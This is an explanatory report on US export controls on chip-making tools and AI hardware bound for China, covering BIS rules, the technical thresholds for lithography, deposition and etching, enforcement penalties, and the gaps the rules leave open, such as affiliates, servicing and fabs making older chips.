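# US Export Controls on Chip-Making Equipment and Data-Centre Hardware to China: What They Restrict and What They Leave Open

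## How do US export controls work, and why do they reach goods made elsewhere?

US export controls require a government licence for certain sales abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the machines that make them and some related hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues and enforces the rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They form part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items with both civilian and military uses. Many of the restricted goods are made outside the United States, so much of the law concerns foreign companies selling foreign products.

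### From tools to trained models

The controls follow a chain of production that runs from chip-making tools to data centres. Toolmakers sell machines that lay thin films on a silicon wafer, print circuit patterns onto it with light, etch the patterns and inspect the result. A chip factory, or fab, puts each wafer through hundreds of these steps. An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple calculations at once. Manufacturers package it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep the processor working. Server makers mount several AI chips in one machine, and data-centre operators network thousands of these chips together and provide power and cooling. A developer uses the installation to train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, often over weeks or months, until the model's outputs improve.

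Training also takes data, algorithms and skilled people, but these are much harder to stop at a border than chips. That leaves mainly hardware to control, since chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. The EAR doesn't cover published software or the results of openly published research, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, so it doesn't restrict sharing a training method described in a public paper. In January 2025, BIS wrote a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It never enforced that control and removed it in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

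BIS justifies the controls in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) by arguing that military AI depends on supercomputing, which depends on "advanced-node" chips (those more advanced than limits set in the EAR), which in turn depend on specialised tools. China could get around a control on one of these by turning to another. If it could not buy AI chips but could buy the tools, it could make its own chips, and BIS gave this as a reason for restricting tools in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). If it could get neither, its companies could still rent the same chips in a data centre abroad, though renting large amounts of computing power this way now requires a licence under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

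The weak point in this reasoning is that computing power does not translate into AI capability at a fixed rate, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. A limit on hardware should therefore slow a developer rather than stop one, and how much it slows them is an empirical question.

### How BIS judges a sale

An exporter works through most of the decision alone and goes to BIS only at the end. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts that determine the exporter's duties: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. These facts matter only if the item is "subject to the EAR", meaning within BIS's jurisdiction. That covers everything inside the United States, including goods passing through, as well as all US-origin items wherever they are and some foreign-made goods. A sale does not necessarily need a licence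 just because the item is subject to the EAR.

The exporter first looks up the item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) on the Commerce Control List. In 3B001, the entry for many chip-making machines, the 3 stands for electronics and the B for production and test equipment. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99. Exporters may classify their own goods without asking BIS, but if they make a mistake, they still need any licence the correct classification requires.

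The exporter then checks the destination. Each ECCN entry gives reasons for control, such as national security, and the exporter looks these up in the Country Chart, which has a cell for each reason and country. An X in the cell means that the sale needs a licence unless an exception applies. For chips and tools, the important category is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, and US export law counts Hong Kong as part of China; these rules treat Macau in the same way. When BIS revised its tool controls in October 2023, it extended them to 21 other embargoed countries, as the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Cambodia left Group D:5 in February 2026.

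Whether an export needs a licence can depend more on the recipient than on the item. BIS keeps an Entity List of named organisations, and exports to them need a licence that it usually refuses. Restrictions on end users and end uses can apply to anything subject to the EAR, so a listing may block even an EAR99 item that an unlisted company could receive without a licence. The list covers only the organisations it names, so their subsidiaries can escape the restrictions. BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which covered any foreign company at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the rule less than two months later because of trade negotiations with China, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027 under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension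 of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

Since November 2023, BIS has also required a licence to supply AI chips anywhere in the world to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule therefore covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. BIS restated it in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

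End-use controls can require a licence for an item that could otherwise be exported freely if the seller knows the buyer will use it for a restricted purpose, such as making advanced-node chips in China. Exporters also have to consider related activities, such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project.

If the sale needs a licence, the exporter checks for a licence exception, a standing permission for certain kinds of transaction. Exceptions can lift requirements that come from the item and the country, but generally not those that come from a prohibited user or use. If no exception covers the sale, the exporter applies for a licence, and BIS decides under the review policy for that class of case. A presumption of denial means that BIS expects to refuse unless the applicant shows why it should not. Under case-by-case review, BIS starts with no presumption either way. In 2024,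 the regulation's general policy for China was to approve civilian items going to civilian users and to apply a presumption of denial to items that would materially help the military.

Because a licence requirement is not a ban, BIS can tighten or loosen trade a great deal by changing how it reviews applications, without changing the control list. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of the Nvidia H200, a powerful AI chip, and of equivalent or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. The chips still needed a licence, but sellers had a better chance of getting one.

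### A foreign machine and a Chinese fab

A hypothetical company is based outside the United States, in a country whose exports these rules do not exempt. It builds a machine that plates cobalt onto wafers, a type listed under ECCN 3B001, and agrees to sell one to a fab in China for $10 million. The machine will never enter the United States, but US law can still apply to the sale, depending on what the machine contains, how the company and its suppliers made it, and who helps with the deal.

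The contents come under the de minimis rule. A foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if its controlled US content exceeds a set share of its value: 25 per cent for most destinations, China included, and 10 per cent for a few, such as Iran. Only some American parts count. Under the method that BIS prescribes, the company must classify each US-origin part and ask whether that part would itself need a licence for the destination. Suppose that the machine holds $3 million of American parts and that $2 million of them would need a licence to go to China. The controlled share is then

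$2 million ÷ $10 million = 20 per cent,

and under the ordinary 25 per cent test the machine is outside the EAR.

A stricter test also applies to this machine. In December 2024 BIS set the threshold at zero for a list of advanced tools bound for Macau or a D:5 country, provided that they contain a US-origin chip from certain categories of the control list. The list of tools includes cobalt-plating machines, so one such chip in the control unit, worth perhaps a few dollars, brings the whole $10 million machine within BIS's jurisdiction. A zero threshold also applies to certain lithography machines for advanced-node fabs, unless the country that first exported the machine has put it on its own control list. Japan did so for one important class in July 2023, according to a footnote in BIS's *De minimis U.S. content*.

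Suppose the company now replaces every American part and buys its control chip from a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) in Asia. The foreign direct product rule can still cover the machine. In its basic form, the rule covers a foreign item that is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or that comes from a plant whose essential equipment, including testing machines, is itself such a product. The rule has several versions, each with its own list of items, destinations or users.

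Since December 2024, the version for chip-making tools has also covered any listed machine that contains a chip from such a plant. If the Asian foundry made, tested or packaged the machine's control chip with equipment based on the specified US technology, the whole machine falls under US jurisdiction, provided the seller knows the machine is going to China. BIS justified this by arguing that such tools contain essential components, including chips, that nobody could produce without US technology, software or tools.

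A less advanced machine would fall under a different version of the rule, which covers a wider range of tools, but only if the buyer is marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List or advanced-node logic or memory chips are made at its site. The corresponding rule for AI chips applies worldwide, since most of them are made in foreign foundries.

Suppose, finally, that the company finds a control chip with no American technology in its design or production. The cobalt machine is then outside the EAR, and the company needs no US licence to ship it. An American employee who helps to supply it might still need one, because BIS also restricts what "US persons" may do. The term covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone inside the country. The restrictions apply only where the activity does not already need a licence under another provision,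 according to the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, the government's online text of the regulation. They cover specified chip-making tools that are bound for China and not subject to the EAR, whatever the end use and whoever the end user. In 2023 BIS narrowed the provision so that it would not unduly hinder Americans who work for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries.

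Two recent penalties show how easily companies get this analysis wrong. Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, moved the assembly and testing of partly US-made equipment to South Korea after a customer was added to the Entity List. Its compliance staff treated the finished machines as Korean under a "substantial transformation" test, which comes from import law and is not in the EAR. BIS treated them as American products, to which the de minimis percentages do not apply, and in February 2026 the company and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million. The German company Bosch was penalised under an older direct product rule. Two of its German subsidiaries had made sensors and car software with equipment and microcontrollers derived from US technology, and Bosch knew that the Chinese company Huawei or its affiliates would be the end users. Miller & Chevalier puts that penalty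 at about $36 million.

The direct product rule also addresses a complaint that companies made to BIS after October 2022. They said that controls imposed by one country would push foreign manufacturers to "design out" American parts, so US suppliers would lose business and China would still get the goods. Manufacturers can stay under a de minimis threshold by buying parts elsewhere, but it is much harder to find a chip whose entire production avoided American tools and software. However, the rule involves a wider claim of US jurisdiction over foreign companies and gives them a stronger reason to look for wholly non-American supply chains in the long run.

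### What the government says it wants

BIS said the October 2022 controls were meant to restrict China's military modernisation and degrade its ability to violate human rights. It feared uses including weapons of mass destruction, electronic warfare, faster military decision-making and high-tech surveillance. Many of the affected buyers are civilian companies. BIS included them because of Military-Civil Fusion, a Chinese state strategy for turning civilian innovation into military strength. In its view, this strategy means that a sale to a civilian customer does not reliably mean civilian use. In 2024, BIS also described China's plan for an "independent and controllable" chip industry as part of the threat.

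The remote-access rule of November 2026 has the more direct aim of undermining the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern to train advanced models on US chips. Following an executive order, it uses "super intelligence" or "SI" where older rules have "AI", but only the wording has changed. Morrison Foerster describes the controls since 2022 as part of an effort to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power behind frontier AI, for both military and civilian purposes. That description fits the chip rules better than a purely military one, because they apply based on where a company is headquartered, whether or not it has military customers. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

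In practice, the controls also serve purposes other than security. The US set aside the Affiliates Rule for the sake of trade talks, and Miller & Chevalier sees export controls increasingly being used as a general tool of foreign policy. Responsibility for writing the rules has also shifted, with BIS (2026) attributing the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

Critics of the first rules also pointed out that Congress had said it preferred to act with other countries, and that BIS had acted before getting agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export-control lists. BIS replied that the danger was too urgent to wait and that it would keep seeking agreement. How well the controls work therefore depends a good deal on what other supplier countries choose to do.

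### The main rules

- October 2022: BIS introduced licence requirements for advanced AI chips and key chip-making tools bound for China, along with limits on US persons' support for advanced chip production there.
- October 2023: BIS revised the chip thresholds, added more tools, extended the tool controls to all of Country Group D:5 and covered chip sales to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad.
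- December 2024: BIS added further tools and HBM, and extended its jurisdiction to foreign tools that contain chips made with US technology.
- January 2025: BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that it never enforced, and separate due-diligence rules for chip foundries and packaging companies, which took effect.
- January 2026: BIS moved the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to case-by-case review for China, subject to conditions.
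- November 2026: BIS required licences for chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, added chip licensing for five countries with a high risk of diversion, and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

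## Which chip-making tools may not be sold to China?

US rules restrict chip-making tools in two ways. BIS lists machines that need a licence for export to China regardless of the buyer. It also restricts many other, more ordinary machines, but only when they are going to a fab that makes advanced chips or to certain named companies. A Chinese maker of simple car chips may therefore be able to buy an etching machine without a licence when a maker of advanced memory chips could not.

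In December 2024, BIS sorted the tools by how fabs use them. The China-wide list covers tools that fabs use only for advanced chips, or that toolmakers designed for that purpose. Tools that help make advanced chips but have "legitimate applications" in older ones went into two new entries, 3B993 and 3B994, which carry neither a nationwide licence requirement nor a presumption of denial. BIS reviews applications for tools on the China-wide list case by case if the buyer falls outside the end-use rules, for instance because it makes no advanced chips, and nothing else about the buyer triggers a licence requirement.

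### What counts as an advanced chip

A logic chip, the kind that does calculations, is advanced if its maker uses a production process of the 16/14-nanometre "node" or finer, or a non-planar transistor. (A nanometre, or nm, is a millionth of a millimetre.) Node names no longer match any one dimension on the chip, so the legal definition ties them to a table in a 2016 industry roadmap. The transistor test is less open to dispute, because a logic chip with non-planar transistors is advanced whatever its maker calls the process. In a planar transistor, current runs through a flat channel at the surface of the silicon. Newer, non-planar designs raise the channel into a thin fin or surround it with the gate, the part that switches the current on and off.

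NAND flash, which stores data without power, is advanced at 128 layers of memory cells or more.

DRAM, a computer's working memory, has given BIS more trouble. The October 2022 rule set the limit at a "half-pitch" of 18 nm, meaning half the distance at which lines in the memory array repeat. Manufacturers could respect that limit and still pack in more memory by using more compact cells or stacking chips, and the definition missed HBM altogether. In December 2024 BIS replaced it with two direct measures. A DRAM chip became advanced if each memory cell took up less than 0.0019 square micrometres (µm²), or if the chip held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. BIS took both figures from the roadmap's model of 18 nm DRAM. The first matches the usual layout, in which a cell covers six squares, each one half-pitch wide:

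6 × 18 nm × 18 nm = 1,944 nm² ≈ 0.0019 µm².

Real 18 nm memory turned out to be less dense than modelled, so the original limits missed some of the factories that BIS had meant to cover. About six weeks later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) raised the cell-area limit to 0.0026 µm² and lowered the density limit to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. It also added a third test, more than 3,000 through-silicon vias (the vertical connections that link stacked chips) per die, and memory that meets any one of the three tests is covered.

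### Lithography

A lithography scanner shines light through a patterned plate, the mask, and projects a shrunken image onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive resist. Once developed, the resist shields some areas and leaves others bare for the next machine. How fine the pattern can be depends on the wavelength of the light and on the lens's numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light it takes in. For the purposes of the rule,

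minimum feature size = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193 nm light. With air between the lens and the wafer, the aperture cannot exceed 1, and a good "dry" lens with an aperture of 0.93 gives a feature size of 52 nm. Immersion scanners fill the gap with water, which raises the aperture to about 1.35 and reduces the feature size to 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, which they steer with mirrors. At an aperture of 0.33, the formula gives a feature size of 10 nm.

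The China-wide list covers every scanner with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, so all EUV machines need a licence. A scanner with a wavelength of 193 nm or longer is listed only if its feature size is 45 nm or less and its "dedicated chuck overlay" is 1.50 nm or less. Overlay is how accurately a scanner lines up a new pattern with one it has already printed on the same wafer. At 193 nm, the 45 nm limit corresponds to a numerical aperture of about 1.07, so in practice it separates immersion machines from dry ones. An immersion scanner with an overlay above 1.50 nm but no higher than 2.40 nm falls under 3B993, and whether it needs a licence depends on the buyer.

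Besides the scanner, EUV controls cover equipment for coating and developing EUV resist, inspecting EUV masks and making the masks' reflective layers. They also cover pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off a mask. In December 2024 BIS added "pattern shaping" tools, which trim an EUV pattern after printing.

### Multiple patterning

A feature size of 36 nm means that an immersion scanner can print lines that repeat every 72 nm at best, counting one line and one gap. In production, about 80 nm is more realistic. Suppose that a chip needs metal lines every 40 nm. An EUV machine can print them in one exposure, while a fab that has only immersion scanners can split the design between two masks:

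1. The first mask prints every second line, so that these lines sit 80 nm apart.
2. The fab etches the lines into a hard mask, a tough layer that preserves the pattern, and coats the wafer with fresh resist.
3. The second mask, shifted by 40 nm, prints the missing lines in the gaps.
4. A further etch transfers both sets of lines to the layer below.

The scanner's optical resolution has not improved. The scanner is limited mainly by how close together it can print neighbouring lines, and a fab can trim each line afterwards to make it narrower.

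Aligning the exposures is the hard part. If the finished lines and gaps are meant to be 20 nm wide and the second exposure lands 2.4 nm off target, the gaps alternate between 17.6 and 22.4 nm. With four exposures the fab could print lines every 20 nm, with 10 nm gaps, but the same error would then narrow a gap by almost a quarter, while an error of 1.5 nm would narrow it by 15 per cent. Lines that are too close can short-circuit, so a difference of less than a nanometre in overlay matters a lot to what a fab can make.

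Fabs can avoid part of this problem with self-aligned patterning. The fab prints lines 80 nm apart, covers them with a thin film and etches the film away everywhere except on the side walls of the lines. It then removes the original lines, leaving two walls for each, so the pattern repeats every 40 nm. A second round reduces this to 20 nm. The film's thickness sets the spacing, so much of the precision comes from deposition and etching machines rather than the scanner. But the method produces only regular stripes, so the fab needs further exposures to cut them into a circuit.

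All of this costs time and working chips. If one pass consists of coating, exposing, developing, etching, cleaning and measuring, four passes take 24 operations instead of six, and each wafer occupies a scanner four times for a single layer. Losses also compound. Imagine a chip with ten such layers, each needing three extra passes, and suppose that every extra pass ruins 1 per cent of the chips. The share that survives the 30 extra passes is

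0.99³⁰ ≈ 74 per cent.

The 1 per cent is an invented figure and is not based on Chinese fabs' actual yields. But the arithmetic shows why withholding EUV machines makes advanced chips scarcer and more expensive but does not make them impossible to produce.

BIS acknowledges that multiple patterning "enables legacy photolithography machines" to make advanced chips, and it has restricted products that make the technique work better. These include machines that deposit dense carbon hard masks and instruments that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm. BIS also restricts software for designing chips that rely on multiple patterning, and computational lithography software, which adjusts masks to compensate for optical distortion. BIS says such software can bring DUV feature sizes below 40 nm. The controls also cover products that raise a restricted DUV scanner's output by more than 1 per cent. In January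 2025 BIS added items designed or modified to improve such a scanner's resolution or overlay, because some upgrades did not count as "specially designed" parts and would not have been covered.

### Deposition and etching

Deposition machines lay down the films from which a chip is built. The China-wide list covers only some of them, defined by material, method and the shape of the space to be filled. The entries target the wiring and contacts of very small transistors. They include machines that plate cobalt and machines that fill channels narrower than 40 nm with tungsten one atomic layer at a time.

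The rules similarly restrict tools that deposit the insulators between wires, based on the film's dielectric constant. A lower constant means less interference between neighbouring wires. One entry covers plasma deposition of films with a constant below 3.3 in gaps between metal lines less than 25 nm wide. Another, added in December 2024, covers machines that deposit a film and cure it with ultraviolet light to reach a constant below 3.0, on metal lines that repeat at less than 24 nm. The rules also cover tools for epitaxy, the growth of crystalline silicon or silicon-germanium, if they combine a cleaning chamber with a growth chamber designed to run at 685 °C or below.

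Entries this narrow can miss other designs that do the same job. After the first rules, a commenter pointed out that the cobalt entry covered electroplating but not electroless plating, which needs no electric current, and BIS added electroless plating in October 2023. In December 2024 BIS changed two entries by deleting a condition about keeping wafers in a high vacuum or inert gas between steps, because transfer pressure varies between systems and BIS wanted the entries to depend on what a machine can do.

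Etching machines remove material, usually with plasma. The newest "gate-all-around" transistors start as alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, and the fab has to remove one without damaging the other. BIS restricts dry and wet etchers that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon. The dry ones need a licence for export to any country, not just China, as do certain directional etchers and EUV masks. These worldwide controls date from September 2024. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* reports that BIS also restricted gate-all-around technology and quantum computers at that time.

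Stacked memory needs a different kind of etching, since its vias run right through the silicon. The December 2024 rule put an etcher on the China-wide list if it cuts faster than 7 micrometres a minute, keeps the depth uniform to within 2 per cent, and makes holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. BIS chose that ratio because it believed older packaging processes do not need holes so deep for their width.

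### Implantation, cleaning and inspection

Ion implanters fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts. An older part of 3B001 covers a few specialised models, such as those that implant oxygen at high energy. Most of the implanters that matter for advanced transistors are in the buyer-dependent entries. Entry 3B993 covers plasma doping, which treats the side walls of fins. Entry 3B994 covers three groups:

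- machines with a beam current between 1 microampere and 5 milliamperes and an energy between 5 and 300 kiloelectronvolts;
- machines with a current above 5 milliamperes and an energy below 5 kiloelectronvolts, which place atoms just under the surface;
- machines that hold the angle of the beam to within 0.1 degrees.

BIS's commentary on the rule describes the second group as high-energy, low-current machines, the reverse of the legal text, which takes precedence. After implantation, a fab heats the wafer to activate the new atoms, but too much heat makes them spread. Entry 3B993 therefore also covers equipment that heats a wafer above 1,000 °C for less than two milliseconds.

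When a wafer dries after cleaning, the liquid's surface tension can pull over tall, thin structures. The China-wide list covers machines that clean one wafer at a time and avoid this by drying it with supercritical carbon dioxide or by sublimation. It also covers wet cleaners that treat the wafer's surface before drying.

The China-wide controls on inspection equipment cover only tools for EUV masks and the blanks they are made from. Whether a tool for inspecting wafers is restricted depends on the buyer. The main threshold for these tools is the ability to find defects of 21 nm or smaller on patterned 300 mm wafers, using either light with a wavelength below 400 nm or one of several specified types of electron beam. Entry 3B994 adds optical instruments with software for measuring non-planar transistors.

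Several kinds of machine appear both on the China-wide list and in the buyer-dependent entries, with a stricter threshold for the China-wide list.

| Type of machine | Licence for any buyer in China | Licence depending on the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| DUV scanner with a feature size of 45 nm or less | Overlay of 1.50 nm or less | Overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm |
| Nanoimprint machine, which stamps the pattern | Overlay below 1.5 nm | Overlay above 1.5 nm and up to 4.0 nm |
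| Directional dry etcher with pulsed radio-frequency power | Gas valves switch in under 300 milliseconds; 20 or more heating zones | Gas valves switch in under 500 milliseconds; 10 or more heating zones |
| Deposition of insulators for DRAM | Dielectric constant above 40; holes more than 200 times as deep as wide | Dielectric constant above 35; holes more than 50 times as deep as wide |
| Deposition of carbon hard masks | Plasma-enhanced; more than 2 micrometres thick and denser than 1.7 g/cm³ | Any chemical vapour deposition; denser than 1.6 g/cm³ |

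### When the buyer is an advanced fab

The end-use control covers much more than these lists. If a seller knows that a factory in China makes advanced-node chips, the seller needs a licence to supply anything subject to the EAR for chip production there, including tools too basic to appear in the lists. If the seller knows that the factory makes chips but cannot tell whether they are advanced, the seller still needs a licence for listed chip-making tools and materials. "Knowledge" in these rules includes having reason to know, so a seller cannot avoid these requirements just by not asking what the factory makes.

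In December 2024 BIS published eight new "red flags", warning signs that a seller has to resolve before going ahead with a sale. One is an order for advanced-node equipment from a fab that supposedly doesn't make advanced chips. Another is a fab building connected to an advanced one so that chips can pass between them during production. BIS normally treats each building as a separate facility, which would allow a company to take deliveries at an older fab beside an advanced one. When the buildings are connected in this way, BIS presumes that both make advanced chips unless the exporter can show otherwise.

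This kind of control depends on what happens to a tool after delivery. Chip-making tools last for years, and a fab may upgrade its process or sell its machines. One commenter told BIS that some Chinese foundries resell all or part of a production line to companies that make military products, and doubted that the US government could control how the buyers used it. BIS replied that such transfers already need its authorisation and that equipment exporters usually have staff on site to help run the machines. On-site staff are a check on the use of complex equipment, but presumably a weaker one on older tools that a fab can run without the manufacturer's help.

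Items on the Commerce Control List also need a licence if a company headquartered in China will use them to develop or produce restricted kinds of chip-making tools. Until December 2024 this rule applied only if the tools being made were "front-end" equipment, which builds the circuits on the wafer. BIS removed that limit, partly because a buyer could claim to be making packaging equipment and then use the parts for front-end machines.

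### The 2023 and 2024 tool rules

The first rules, in October 2022, put restricted tools in a separate entry, 3B090. After reading 43 sets of comments, BIS abolished that entry in October 2023 and moved its contents to 3B001 and 3B002, which exporters already knew. The 2023 rule also added more types of equipment and wrote the definitions of "advanced-node" chips and "EUV" into the regulations.

The larger December 2024 package covered, by BIS's count, 24 types of equipment and three types of software tool, and it came with 140 additions to the Entity List. BIS also loosened some controls, moving seven kinds of equipment off the China-wide list and into 3B993 because fabs also use them widely for older chips. These included the less accurate immersion scanners, some annealing and cleaning machines, and etchers that cut holes more than 30 times as deep as they are wide.

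The software controls cover programs for designing packages that combine several chips, as well as multiple-patterning and computational lithography tools. BIS also clarified that a licence key needs the same authorisation as the software it unlocks. If a company is added to the Entity List while using an American design program, its supplier may need an export licence to renew the key.

The package also created the two foreign direct product rules for tools. The first covers foreign-made versions of the tools on the China-wide list, such as the cobalt-plating machine in the earlier example.

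The second rule originally applied only to organisations marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List, 16 of them in that package, but it covers much simpler machines. A die bonder, which fixes finished chips into their packages, can need a licence under this rule if a Footnote 5 company is a party to the sale. Nearly all such machines contain a chip, and BIS presumes that any chip was made with some American equipment because it considers that equipment so common in chip factories. A foreign seller therefore has to investigate before it can conclude that its product falls outside the rule. Both rules have exemptions for suppliers in certain allied countries. BIS generally reviews applications involving Footnote 5 buyers case by case if a foreign machine that it cannot control would do the same job, since a refusal would then achieve little.

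In January 2025 BIS extended the Footnote 5 rule to unlisted fabs that make advanced logic or DRAM chips, but left out makers of NAND flash. An unlisted Chinese company that makes 200-layer flash memory is therefore still outside this rule, although the general end-use control still covers American tools sold to it.

BIS does not appear to have changed the tool thresholds since then. Its January 2026 rule on the H200 amended the section of the regulations that contains the end-use control, but according to the Federal Register text, it did so to match the new review policy for chips. Pressure for further limits has shifted towards the sub-systems inside the machines. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for closing loopholes in the controls on these sub-systems, as Miller & Chevalier notes.

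## Which tools, parts and services do the US rules still allow?

Chinese fabs lawfully buy a great deal of foreign equipment. Toolmakers billed $49.31 billion for equipment in China in 2025, compared with $49.55 billion in 2024, according to SEAJ (2026), the Japanese equipment makers' association. China was the largest market, ahead of Taiwan at $31.50 billion. Its share of world billings fell from 42 to 37 per cent, mainly because other regions bought more. SEAJ sorts its figures by region, so they should include what Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC buy for their plants in China.

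*Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), a bipartisan investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, looked at the five biggest suppliers of chip-making equipment: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Chinese companies legally bought $38 billion of equipment from them in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. TrendForce's *U.S. Lawmakers Say China Bought Nearly $40B in Chipmaking Gear* (2025) puts China's share of the five companies' revenue at nearly 39 per cent.

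Purchases grew by two-thirds over the two years in which BIS wrote most of its tool rules. Some of the growth probably came from fabs that expected tighter limits and stockpiled tools, and some came from factories that make older chips, but the totals don't show how much each contributed.

### Older chips and unlisted fabs

A machine outside the China-wide list needs a licence only if something about the buyer triggers one. An unlisted company that makes older chips can order dry scanners, ion implanters and ordinary etchers from the United States without a licence from BIS. This is the largest gap, and BIS left it on purpose to avoid cutting off the production of older chips.

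But many of the same machines also work in advanced fabs. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry, offers processes from 350 nm down to 7 nm, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*. Between 2016 and 2020, SMIC bought 180 tools from Applied Materials for about $1.4 billion. Most needed no licence at the time because they were classified as EAR99 or under 3B991, a broad entry for less specialised chip-making equipment.

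A seller also has to find out what a fab makes, and the fab is usually the main source. If the fab says it makes older chips and nothing contradicts it, the seller can ship. The December 2024 red flags make wilful blindness riskier, but they don't help much with a plant that makes older chips today and switches to advanced ones in three years.

The House Select Committee on the CCP particularly objects that some advanced DUV lithography equipment is barred to certain Chinese companies but can still be sold to others in China. Companies on the Entity List can sometimes buy equipment under licence too. BIS listed SMIC in 2020 under what the committee calls a permissive licensing policy, and later granted licences for tools. Applied Materials alone applied for hundreds of licences to supply SMIC between the listing and 2023.

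### Affiliates of listed companies

After BIS listed SMIC, Applied Materials kept shipping products to SMIC affiliates that BIS had not listed. BIS mentions these shipments in its order as background but does not charge them as a violation.

The Affiliates Rule would close most of this gap. Its 50 per cent threshold counts indirect holdings and adds together the stakes of all listed owners. The rule would cover a fab owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another, but not if the second stake were 19 per cent, even if the two companies ran the fab together. Miller & Chevalier notes that BIS borrowed the idea from the Treasury's financial sanctions, and that the rule also covers companies owned by those on a separate list of military end users.

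BIS's suspension of the rule was due to end on 9 November 2026, but on 5 November BIS filed the extension to 10 January 2027. On 9 November China's commerce ministry extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 US entities by two months. The ministry linked its decision to the latest round of trade talks with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). BIS's notice gives no reason, but the matching dates suggest that both governments were extending the same truce.

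As of early December 2026, the rule is not in force, but it will take effect automatically in January unless BIS acts again. BIS says it will consider the public comments in later rulemaking, so the rule could still change. For now, a listed company's unlisted subsidiary can buy whatever any other unlisted company can, though the end-use control still applies if the subsidiary makes advanced chips.

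### Parts, servicing and machines already in China

China can also build its own tools out of imported parts. The control on supplying Chinese toolmakers covers only items on the Commerce Control List. It does not cover EAR99 parts, which can include some of the flowmeters, pressure transmitters and programmable controllers that fabs use. An unlisted Chinese toolmaker could buy such parts from the United States without a licence and use them in a machine that an American company could not sell to the same customer. Parts from Europe or Japan may fall outside the EAR altogether.

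The US government has said it wants to close the gap for sub-systems. BIS planned to carry out the export-control parts of the AI Action Plan when it formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule. But the November 2026 rule that ended the Diffusion Rule dealt with chips and remote access.

The EAR restrict exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, and a fab that keeps running a tool it received before a restriction is doing none of these. Many of SMIC's 180 Applied Materials tools are still in operation. A fab that expects a new rule therefore has good reason to order early, and its suppliers have reason to deliver quickly. Applied Materials made its last unlicensed direct shipment of ion implanters to SMIC on 21 September 2020, four days before BIS imposed a licence requirement. A fab may still need a licence to sell a machine to another Chinese company.

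Complex tools need regular maintenance, which gives the US government some influence over machines already in China. Spare parts, software updates and technical instructions can themselves be exports. If they are subject to the EAR and go to a listed company or an advanced fab, the supplier needs a licence, even if the original machine arrived lawfully without one. BIS also limits what American engineers may do for advanced fabs. Servicing tools at an unlisted fab that makes older chips usually requires no licence.

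Payne and Sivakumar's law-firm note, *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, advises toolmakers to re-examine their servicing and software support because BIS is paying more attention to both. A broader servicing ban would hurt fabs sooner than a ban on new tools, since it would affect equipment they already depend on.

### Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC in China

Some of the most advanced plants in China belong to companies from allied or friendly countries. Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips there, and TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, has a fab in Nanjing. The October 2022 rules would have required their suppliers to apply for licences, so BIS gave the companies waivers.

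In 2023 BIS extended the two South Korean waivers through its "validated end-user" programme. The programme, which dates from 2007, lets suppliers ship approved items to approved facilities under a general authorisation instead of individual licences. BIS had worked with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting chip supply chains, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS says VEU program is loophole* (2025).

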